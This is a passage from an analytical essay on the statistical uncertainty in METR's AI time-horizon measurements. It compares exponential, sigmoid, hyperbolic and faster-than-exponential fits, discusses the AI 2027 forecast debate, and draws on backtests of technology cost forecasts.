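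The weaker model has successes on tasks shorter than its horizon and failures on longer ones, and together they determine where the curve falls. The stronger model has almost no failures, so its curve has to fall somewhere beyond the longest task, and a few attempts determine where. The lower end of its interval is better constrained because the model has passed many tasks that take a few hours.

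METR's real set also had too few long tasks. None of its 228 tasks was longer than 30 hours, and of the 31 that took at least eight hours, people had completed only five under timed conditions. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. More long tasks do reduce the uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its central estimate before the January revision and 2.3 times afterwards.

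Running the same tasks more often helps much less than adding different ones. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An eighth attempt at a task therefore adds little to the first seven.

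A few tasks can make a large difference even in the real data. Opus 4.6's horizon falls when METR (2026) leaves out the publicly available tasks, and METR traced almost all of that drop to a small group of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 failed one of these problems every time, and Opus 4.6 solved it every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate and suspects the drop shows how much a small number of tasks can matter.

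The usual error bars also leave out errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual testers' times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than they seem, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. One rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, although METR can't rule out any value from zero to 60%. The same errors probably make 80% horizons too short.

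### Why a slope can be firmer than a level

Uncertainty in how long tasks take humans affects the doubling time much less than it affects the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post of 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Every horizon, however, could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the testers as a group were unusually slow or fast, by as much as individual testers typically differ from one another. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%.

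The reason is that multiplying a number by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm. If the true times are a factor k larger than the recorded ones, each true horizon is k × h, and

log2(k × h) = log2 k + log2 h

Multiplying every horizon by the same constant k shifts every point on the logarithmic chart by log2 k and leaves the slope of the line unchanged. For example, if three imaginary models have measured horizons of 15, 40 and 60 minutes, but the testers were 2.3 times slower than typical professionals, the corrected horizons are about 6.5, 17 and 26 minutes. The last is still four times the first.

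A 2.3-fold error in the starting level shifts the forecast date for reaching a given task length, but the shift is smaller when growth is faster. The error equals 1.2 doublings, which take about eight months at the original doubling time of seven months and about four months at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Models partly share the errors that come from the choice of tasks. If the one-hour tasks in the set happen to be easy for AI, every model that attempts them gets a longer horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors were highly correlated between models for this reason, and were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

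The doubling time will be wrong if the recorded times are off by a factor that varies with task length. Suppose they are right for long tasks but twice the true times for short ones. The first imaginary model's horizon then drops from 15 minutes to 7.5, while the last model's stays at 60. That makes three doublings in a year instead of two, so the doubling time is four months instead of six.

Inaccurate estimates of how long tasks take people may have distorted the doubling time measured on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it and found a doubling time of around 70 days, against 104 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. But the times for SWE-bench Verified were estimates of how long an engineer already familiar with the code would need. Compared with the times METR's contractors took, these estimates were especially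 low for the easiest tasks, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

ErnestScribbler points to another possible error of this kind, which we can't confirm or rule out from METR's public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled testers, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than the testers on the easier tasks would have needed. Recent models' time horizons should then be longer, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

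Nguyen and Fithian used the models' results to estimate how difficult each task was for AI and how that difficulty depends on the time humans take to complete it. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons of a few minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

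They don't dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results partly supports METR's chart. When they rescaled the models' estimated ability and plotted it without converting it back into minutes, the points were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's straight-line assumption seems to have smoothed over the flat stretch. The chart may therefore track ability on these tasks better than it tracks time horizons in minutes.

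Longer tasks could bring more flat stretches, or steep ones. On a flat stretch, a small improvement in models would double the horizon several times, while on a steep one, the horizon might barely grow even as models kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that tasks beyond 30 hours will follow the same line as the shorter ones.

The robustness check is also limited because ErnestScribbler changed the human times but kept METR's tasks. When METR changed the tasks in its January revision, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth. In its March note, METR calls the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in the horizons, ahead of any choice in the analysis.

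### How the starting date changes the rate

Kwa and colleagues found early on that their estimate of the doubling time depended on the starting date. Their first task set had no tasks shorter than a minute, so they could only measure models from 2023 onwards. The doubling time was about six months for nine models from 2023 and 2024, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, but about three months for the 2024 models alone. Only two of the models were from 2023, and the researchers decided that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust.

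Kwa and colleagues therefore wrote 66 very short tasks, which let them measure models as far back as GPT-2 in 2019. The six-month trend, extended backwards, fit the older models fairly well, and the full period gave the well-known doubling time of seven months. The 2024 speed-up still appeared, even when they gave credit for partial success, but they found it hard to distinguish from noise. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the evidence for the speed-up at first consisted of only six data points.

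Measuring over a long period averages out the luck of individual models, but it also averages over any real change in pace. If growth did speed up in 2024, the seven-month figure describes 2019 to 2025 well but is too slow for projecting beyond 2025. The change would show up sooner in a short period, but a few good releases could also look like a new trend. The result also depends on which models are included within a period. *METR Time Horizons* got 3.5 months from METR's revised estimates for 2024 and 2025, while METR's own fit since 2024 gave 2.9 months.

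### Success rates and domains

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably but has so far had little effect on the doubling time. In the original study, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, but they doubled every 213 days, compared with 212 for the 50% horizons. Under the formula for the 80% horizon, the doubling times are equal if every model has the same slope β, because one horizon is then always the same fraction of the other. METR later found that a common slope for all models predicted their results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each.

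The two rates would differ if newer models had flatter or steeper curves than older ones. METR expects horizons at even higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Doubling times vary much more across different kinds of work. In METR's 2025 study of time horizons across domains, they ranged from 2.5 to 17 months on nine benchmarks, equivalent to 28-fold and 1.6-fold growth a year, respectively. A doubling time of seven months or 3.6 months therefore describes METR's mix of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and projecting it onto other work could give estimates that are too high or too low.

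The method may not give a usable horizon for some kinds of work. It relies on longer tasks being harder for AI, but Nguyen and Fithian note that for tasks that involve understanding videos, METR found only a weak link between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it. When the link is weak, the success curve is nearly flat, so the point where it crosses 50% means little.

The recent acceleration may also be specific to certain fields. Epoch AI found it in three measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for success. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, when models had no external tools. But it had only about a year of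 WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

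## Which curve fits the data

A fixed-multiple projection assumes that the doubling time stays the same, but forecasters have fitted several other curves to METR's data. In some, models can complete tasks of any length within a few years, and in others, task length levels off at a few hours.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and sigmoid growth

In these formulas H is the time horizon and t is time. The other letters are constants that the forecaster fits or assumes.

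| Shape | Formula | What happens to the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | H = H0 × 2^(t/d) | Stays at d |
| Faster than exponential (one example) | H = H0 × 2^(t/d + ct²), with c above zero | Keeps shrinking |
| Hyperbolic | H = A / (T − t)^q | Shrinks to zero at date T |
| Sigmoid | H = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Keeps lengthening |

Growth is exponential when the gain per month is proportional to H. If the gain is proportional to H², perhaps because better AI speeds up AI research, the curve is a hyperbola with q = 1, which becomes infinite at date T. Nobody expects to measure an infinite horizon, so the formula must stop working before T. "Faster than exponential" describes any curve whose doubling time shrinks, including the hyperbola.

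A sigmoid has a ceiling, L, and growth slows as H approaches it. The date m is the inflection point, when H is half of L and the gain in minutes per month is largest.

Long before m, the term e^(−k(t − m)) is so large that adding 1 to it makes almost no difference, so the formula is close to H = L × e^(k(t − m)), which is exponential growth. The next table compares an exponential that starts at one minute with a sigmoid whose ceiling is 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours.

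| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential, minutes | Sigmoid, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 8 | 256 | 205 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 819 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 964 |

After seven doublings, the exponential and the sigmoid with a 17-hour ceiling differ by 11%, while the error bars on a real model's horizon often span a factor of two in each direction. A sigmoid with a ceiling ten times higher would reach 126 minutes by then, so you couldn't tell from the data whether the ceiling was 17 hours or 170. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a sigmoid. As long as growth shows no sign of slowing, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

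### Four curves through the same points

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post that reanalyzes METR's revised data from January 2026, uses a method from educational testing. Like the ECI, it estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. It assumes that difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, plus some random scatter, because two one-hour tasks needn't be equally hard. If ability rises in a straight line over time, the time horizon therefore grows exponentially.

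The post's author let ability follow four different paths over time and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. All four did about equally well. Their forecasts, with 95% intervals in brackets, are far apart:

| Path of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
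| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law (can bend either way) | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic reach the first threshold ten months apart and the second 31 months apart. The intervals are also too narrow, as the author points out, because the calculation treats the human times as exact.

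The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. At that rate, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours would reach 160 hours, a month of working time, in late summer 2027. The later date in the table makes sense only if a month means about 720 hours, including nights and weekends. Understanding AI counted a month as 160 hours when it projected month-long tasks in 2028, so the two forecasts are further apart than their dates suggest.

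Whether a slowdown looks likely depends on the formula. The power law could have bent downwards, but the data did not support a bend. Yet the levelling-off curve, which must eventually bend downwards, fitted as well as the others. The author also tried a hyperbola, in which the horizon becomes infinite at a particular date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the author's starting assumption, so the data provided almost no information about it.

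A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these shapes would probably fit the early models badly. The author refitted all four shapes to the full data set, and their scores became even closer. But adding the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet creates a visible kink in the trend, which no single smooth curve fits well.

The post also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. A model that solves a one-hour task of average difficulty 80% of the time will solve a randomly chosen one-hour task less often, because the harder tasks lower its success rate more than the easier ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gave an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen ones. METR had reported about 15 minutes.

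METR's staff replied that their curve already includes the hard tasks at each length, and the author withdrew the claim that METR measures only typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis treated some of the error in researchers' guesses of human times as real differences in difficulty. Two careful people using similar methods got results that differed by about a factor of 20.

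Even an error that large mostly shifts the projected dates. Moving from average to random tasks delays the one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months on the straight-line fit, from February 2029 to October 2030, and by 11 months on the quadratic fit.

### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that capabilities are levelling off. It fits a sigmoid to the 50% time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date. METR's original study had put the inflection far in the future.

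They also proposed a reason for a slowdown. In their second model, a language model's ability is the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training that companies began adding in 2024:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Here γ1 and γ2 (gamma) are fitted constants, and "base" and "reasoning" each follow a sigmoid over time. Reasoning counts as zero for models without it. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough of the same size.

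Their theorem concerns a simpler case, in which several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection. Its growth rate then falls each time a component levels off, reaching zero after the last inflection. With three components, the rate falls from three units to two, then one, then zero. A series of separate technologies can therefore look like one long exponential, even though each technology levels off.

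The theorem fits METR's data less well than it seems to. Growth in a product of this kind can only slow down, whereas METR's measurements show growth speeding up after 2023. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because reasoning multiplies the horizon by a factor that starts at one and then rises, but the theorem doesn't cover that model.

The main evidence for the sigmoid is a comparison of errors. Ge and colleagues took the gap in minutes between each curve and METR's horizon for each language model, squared the gaps, and averaged them. The average was 27 for the simple sigmoid, 204 for the two-technology model and 340 for METR's exponential, where a lower number means a closer fit.

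METR, though, had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which weights errors differently. A curve that puts GPT-2's horizon at five minutes, when it was about two seconds, is wrong by a factor of 150 but adds only 25 to the sum of squared errors in minutes. A curve that misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by just 10% adds 188. In raw minutes, the fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. In logarithms, the GPT-2 error would be enormous and the GPT-5 error would hardly matter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that their two-technology model has more adjustable parameters than METR's line.

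A better test is to compare the curve with later models. Since a sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, the published error is enough to put a limit on it:

1. An average squared error of 27.37 over 15 models adds up to 411, so the curve can't miss any one model by much more than 20 minutes.
2. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the curve stood no higher than about 157 minutes on that day.
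3. The inflection was two months earlier, when the curve was lower still. The ceiling is therefore below 2 × 157 minutes, or about five and a quarter hours.

The paper is dated 9 February 2026 but doesn't include Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR had published a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on 19 December 2025. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and, after correcting a modelling mistake in early March, estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the lower end of the 95% interval for that estimate at 5.3 hours, which is already at the ceiling.

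METR tested Opus 4.6 on its revised test, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than before. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about eight hours. That is below Opus 4.6's score of 12 hours but above the seven hours it scored without the public tasks, so this model alone doesn't quite settle the matter. Later models do, since an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, although METR considers measurements in that range noisy, and by November public models had reached 27 hours on harder tasks. The two-technology model has done little better so far. Four months after its plateau was due to begin, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling every 3.6 months.

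Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible and asked researchers to check which models predicted better as new data came in. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but states the same aim. They have a point about fragility. METR's fit put the inflection far in the future and theirs put it in the past, so the data could not have located it.

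### The same error in favour of a hyperbola

A similar mix-up between minutes and logarithms had earlier produced the opposite conclusion. Soon after GPT-5's release, a contributor to the forum LessWrong fitted hyperbolas to METR's horizons and found much smaller errors than with an exponential. The fitted horizon became infinite in November 2025 with q = 1, in May 2026 with q = 2 and in November 2026 with q = 3.

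Another user read the code and saw that it fitted the hyperbolas to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the raw horizons. This gave a total squared error of 0.21 for the hyperbola with q = 2 and 1.29 for the exponential. When the user fitted the exponential to the raw horizons as well, its error fell to 0.11, below the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted better when both were fitted to logarithms. The first contributor agreed and corrected the post. All three dates have since passed, and every measured horizon is still finite.

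Logarithms are the better choice for time horizons because the measurement errors grow in proportion to the horizon. Estimates of two minutes and ten hours might each be too low by a factor of two, which is an error of two minutes in the first case and ten hours in the second. A fit to raw minutes treats both horizons as if METR had measured them to within the same number of minutes.

Choosing the right units rules out a curve that wrongly seemed to fit best, but it doesn't show which curve is correct. The user who corrected the hyperbola also fitted a sigmoid and a double exponential (an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially). By eye, both matched the data about as well as the plain exponential, but the sigmoid predicted much slower growth from then on and the double exponential much faster growth.

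### How long trends last

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that knowing an exponential must end doesn't help us predict when. He is replying to the common argument that AI progress will level off soon because every exponential ends eventually. He lists forecasters who predicted a leveling-off too early. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten out, and energy forecasters expected the same of solar power, but both trends continued. He puts Ge and colleagues' sigmoid first on the list. The curve deserves the criticism, but the placement is harsh on the paper, which disclaimed any forecast.

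He hand-picked his examples, and one of them shows the opposite. The air speed record rose through several generations of engine, as each reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. This resembles Ge and colleagues' view of AI, in which growth lasts as long as breakthroughs keep coming.

Alexander prefers to forecast from an understanding of what drives the trend. For anyone without that understanding, he suggests Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. He gives the example of a walker who comes across a geyser. Another eruption within the hour is quite likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but would be a remarkable coincidence if the last one was 100,000 years ago.

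He dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within two more years at 22%. The figure comes from a Pareto distribution, under which a trend of age a lasts at least another s years with probability

a / (a + s)

For a = 7 and s = 2, this is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance of an earlier end is 22%. The median remaining life is seven years.

The chance that the trend ends within two years depends heavily on when it started. Alexander also mentions 2017 as a possible start, which would make the trend nine years old and the chance 18%. But he counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and several analyses find that growth sped up in 2024. Counted from then, the trend is two years old and the chance is 50%. Anyone who projects the recent doubling time of three or four months is extrapolating this younger trend, so the 22% doesn't apply to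 their projection.

The result also depends on the form of the distribution. Alexander in effect sets the formula's exponent to 1, and setting it to 2 raises the 22% to 40%. He admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. The rule also assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, but people began charting AI's growth because it had become spectacular.

The 22% is the chance that the old trend breaks in either direction, by speeding up or slowing down, so it isn't an estimate of how likely AI progress is to stall.

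### Doublings that get shorter

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story about AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. Behind it is a model of when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do everything its best engineers do, but faster and more cheaply. One version of the model starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. The team gave a 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Leaving aside any help that AI gives to research, n doublings then take

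4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is.

| Doublings | Months from the start | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 18 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 40 | 30 years |
| 30 | 43 | 31,000 years |

After 45 months, the horizon would be 256 hours with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, but infinite on the AI 2027 curve.

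A physicist who blogs as titotal criticized this curve in June 2025, partly because it reaches an infinite horizon on the same date whatever the starting value, even if today's AI could only manage tasks that take a nanosecond. The AI 2027 team's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time, which moves the whole curve to the right.

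This is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example, but the date depends on two numbers that the data barely constrain. In later work, the team's central estimate was that each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, instead of 10%. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 56 months instead of 45.

The team's main argument for a faster-than-exponential curve is that an exponential never reaches infinity. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because its success rate would not drop below 80% at any length. Growth must therefore become faster than exponential at some point before such an AI exists. titotal doubts that an infinite horizon means anything, since it describes a task that would take a person forever.

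They also argue that long tasks have more in common than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning and correcting mistakes, skills that are much the same in every field. titotal suspects the reverse for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short exercises.

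Even if the team is right about where the curve ends up, the argument doesn't establish when it starts to bend. They accept that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, though they think an earlier bend is more likely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, expects the effect to become substantial for tasks that take people weeks to months. The longest horizon METR has reported is 27 hours, or between three and four working days, so the data can't yet test his version of the theory.

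The two sides agree on more than the titles of their posts suggest. titotal drew two faster-than-exponential curves that both fitted METR's data closely. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI 2027 team replied that they liked this part and it would have suited their own blog.

titotal also found a mistake in how the model handled AI's contribution to research. Run backwards to 2022, it implied a research speed well below what people would have managed with no AI at all. Fixing this delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. With every correction from titotal and another critic, plus a few of the team's own, the median under Lifland's assumptions went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The team nevertheless came to think that it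 should have given the faster-than-exponential curve more than 45%.

### A bend, a kink or a step

A trend can also speed up without following a smooth curve. *METR Time Horizons* describes a kink in 2024, when growth rose from about threefold to tenfold a year. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power and companies can no longer increase that share so quickly. On this view, the recent growth is exponential but temporary, and a curve that keeps accelerating would overshoot.

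The most direct evidence of a further acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. If that feedback keeps strengthening, growth will be faster than exponential, for the reason the hyperbola's formula assumes.

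*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post about the assessment, points out that the public models alone also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. The author thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

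The difference between a single jump and a lasting change of pace matters more in longer forecasts. Suppose a 160-hour horizon is 12 months away on the old trend and a much longer one is 48 months away. A single jump worth four months of progress brings them forward to 8 and 44 months, while a lasting doubling of the pace brings them forward to 6 and 24.

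## How errors grow from months to years, and how forecasters test a trend

Forecasters who agree that growth will stay exponential can still make very different predictions, because differences in doubling time compound. The table compares METR's original doubling time of seven months, the 4.3 months from the straight-line fit in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and METR's 3.6 months from November 2026.

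| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times | 380 times |
| 4.3 months | 2.6 times | 6.9 times | 48 times | 15,900 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times | 102 times | 104,000 times |

The largest multiple is only 1.8 times the smallest after six months, but about 270 times the smallest after five years. The error bars on a single model's time horizon are often wider than a factor of 1.8, so half a year of results would hardly show which projection was right.

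The three rates come from different tasks and different years, which explains some of the spread. But one study's own margin of error is enough to cause a similar problem. The 95% interval around the 4.3-month estimate runs from 3.7 to 5.1 months:

| Time ahead | Multiple at 5.1 months | Multiple at 3.7 months | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 5.1 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
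| 24 months | 26 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 60 months | 3,500 | 76,000 | 22 |

After t months, the ratio between projections with doubling times of 3.7 and 5.1 months is 2^(t × (1/3.7 − 1/5.1)). On a logarithmic chart, the two lines separate by about 0.9 doublings a year, which looks harmless.

Forecast dates vary much less than forecast multiples. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth, take 37 months at one end of the interval and 51 months at the other. Over five years, the same interval gives growth of anywhere from 3,500-fold to 76,000-fold. The range of dates is much more useful to someone making plans.

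The interval also assumes that the trend is a straight line, although other curves fit the data about as well. It covers only uncertainty about the average rate in the past, so it leaves out chance variation in the coming years.

### Good and bad years add up

Technology forecasters often describe a noisy exponential trend as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the quantity, then

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

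The drift, μ (mu), is the average yearly change. The shock is a random amount that averages zero and has a typical size K. Without the shocks, the result is the straight line of a fixed-multiple projection.

A least-squares fit usually assumes instead that there is a true line and that each measurement lands a little above or below it. Suppose a quantity doubles twice a year on average, but one lucky year brings three doublings. If the extra doubling was noise around a line, as with a lucky test result, the next year will probably bring only one doubling as the quantity returns to the line. In a random walk, the extra doubling is permanent, and growth continues from the higher level at two doublings a year. A new training method that every later model keeps is more like this second case.

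Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far wrong a projection will typically go if progress is a random walk. Their forecaster takes the average change over the last m years and adds it to the latest value once for each of the next τ (tau) years. The error is then

τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The shocks partly cancel, so the expected square of their sum grows only in proportion to τ. The error in the drift doesn't cancel, because the forecaster repeats it every year. Its expected square is K²/m for one year and τ² times as much for τ years. Together they give:

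expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate K, and the formula works only if m is more than 3.

This example uses an imaginary AI trend with five yearly changes on record and shocks of half a doubling a year. The typical error below is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Years ahead (τ) | Part from shocks (τ) | Part from drift (τ²/m) | Typical error in doublings | Typical error as a factor |
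|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 3.9 | 15 |

The two parts of the error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. In longer forecasts, most of the error comes from not knowing the drift. With 16 yearly changes instead of five, the typical five-year error would be a factor of 2.6. If the forecaster knew the drift and K exactly, the error would still be a factor of 2.2.

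Testing more models from the same years wouldn't help much. The average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the values in between don't affect it. Extra models reduce measurement error and improve the estimate of K, but only more years of data can give a precise estimate of a random walk's drift. METR's whole record covers about seven years, and the faster growth since 2024 covers fewer than three.

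### Backtests on solar panels, transistors and beer

A backtest shows whether such formulas describe real technologies. The forecaster picks a past date, makes forecasts using only data from before it, and scores them against what happened next.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for the costs of 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each, and compared six laws. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. The other four laws used annual production, a one-year lag or a combination of these ideas.

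Wright's law made the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as good. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. So a curve's close fit to METR's chart is weak evidence that it will forecast well, especially if it has an extra parameter.

The two leading laws did about equally well because production of nearly all the technologies had grown roughly exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then the cost falls by 20% every two years, which is Moore's law. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later backtested both laws and found that they nearly always missed in the same direction and by similar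 amounts. If projecting from the calendar and from cumulative spending gives the same AI forecast, the agreement therefore adds little evidence, and neither method shows what would happen if spending stopped growing.

Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Errors also grew with the length of the forecast. For example, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to project that home solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error that put it between 3 and 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is four times the bottom in 2020 and about 28 times the bottom in 2030.

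They had fitted a line through all the years, so their solar forecast began with a sudden drop from the last recorded price to the line. O'Neill and colleagues' projection to 2030 also follows a fitted line. Farmer and Lafond instead started from the latest value, which they found more accurate on average, particularly over short periods.

Farmer and Lafond's backtest covered 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, Japanese beer and many industrial chemicals. At every possible date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. Many of these overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent tests. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated cost histories, applied the same procedure to them and checked whether the real errors were of a size that chance would produce.

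The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the simple version of the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Good years tend to follow good years, and bad years tend to follow bad ones, so the shocks cancel less than they would if they were independent. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every distance. Doubling the squared error in the imaginary AI example raises the typical five-year miss from a factor of 4.7 to about 9.

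This is good evidence that steady trends can be forecast, but the backtest mostly covers trends that lasted. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power and crude oil. They report that their basic results don't depend much on which data they include, but they chose which technologies to remove using each one's full history, which a forecaster halfway through it wouldn't have had.

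Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year and hardly strayed from its trend. DNA sequencing improved fastest, halving in cost about every ten months, and its yearly shocks were nearly as large as its yearly progress. Extending the fitted relationship to a seven-month doubling gives a K of about 1.3 doublings a year and raises the typical five-year error in the example from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of about 60. I don't put much weight on that number, because no technology in the data improved so fast, the data are costs and not task lengths, and METR's line has been strikingly straight.

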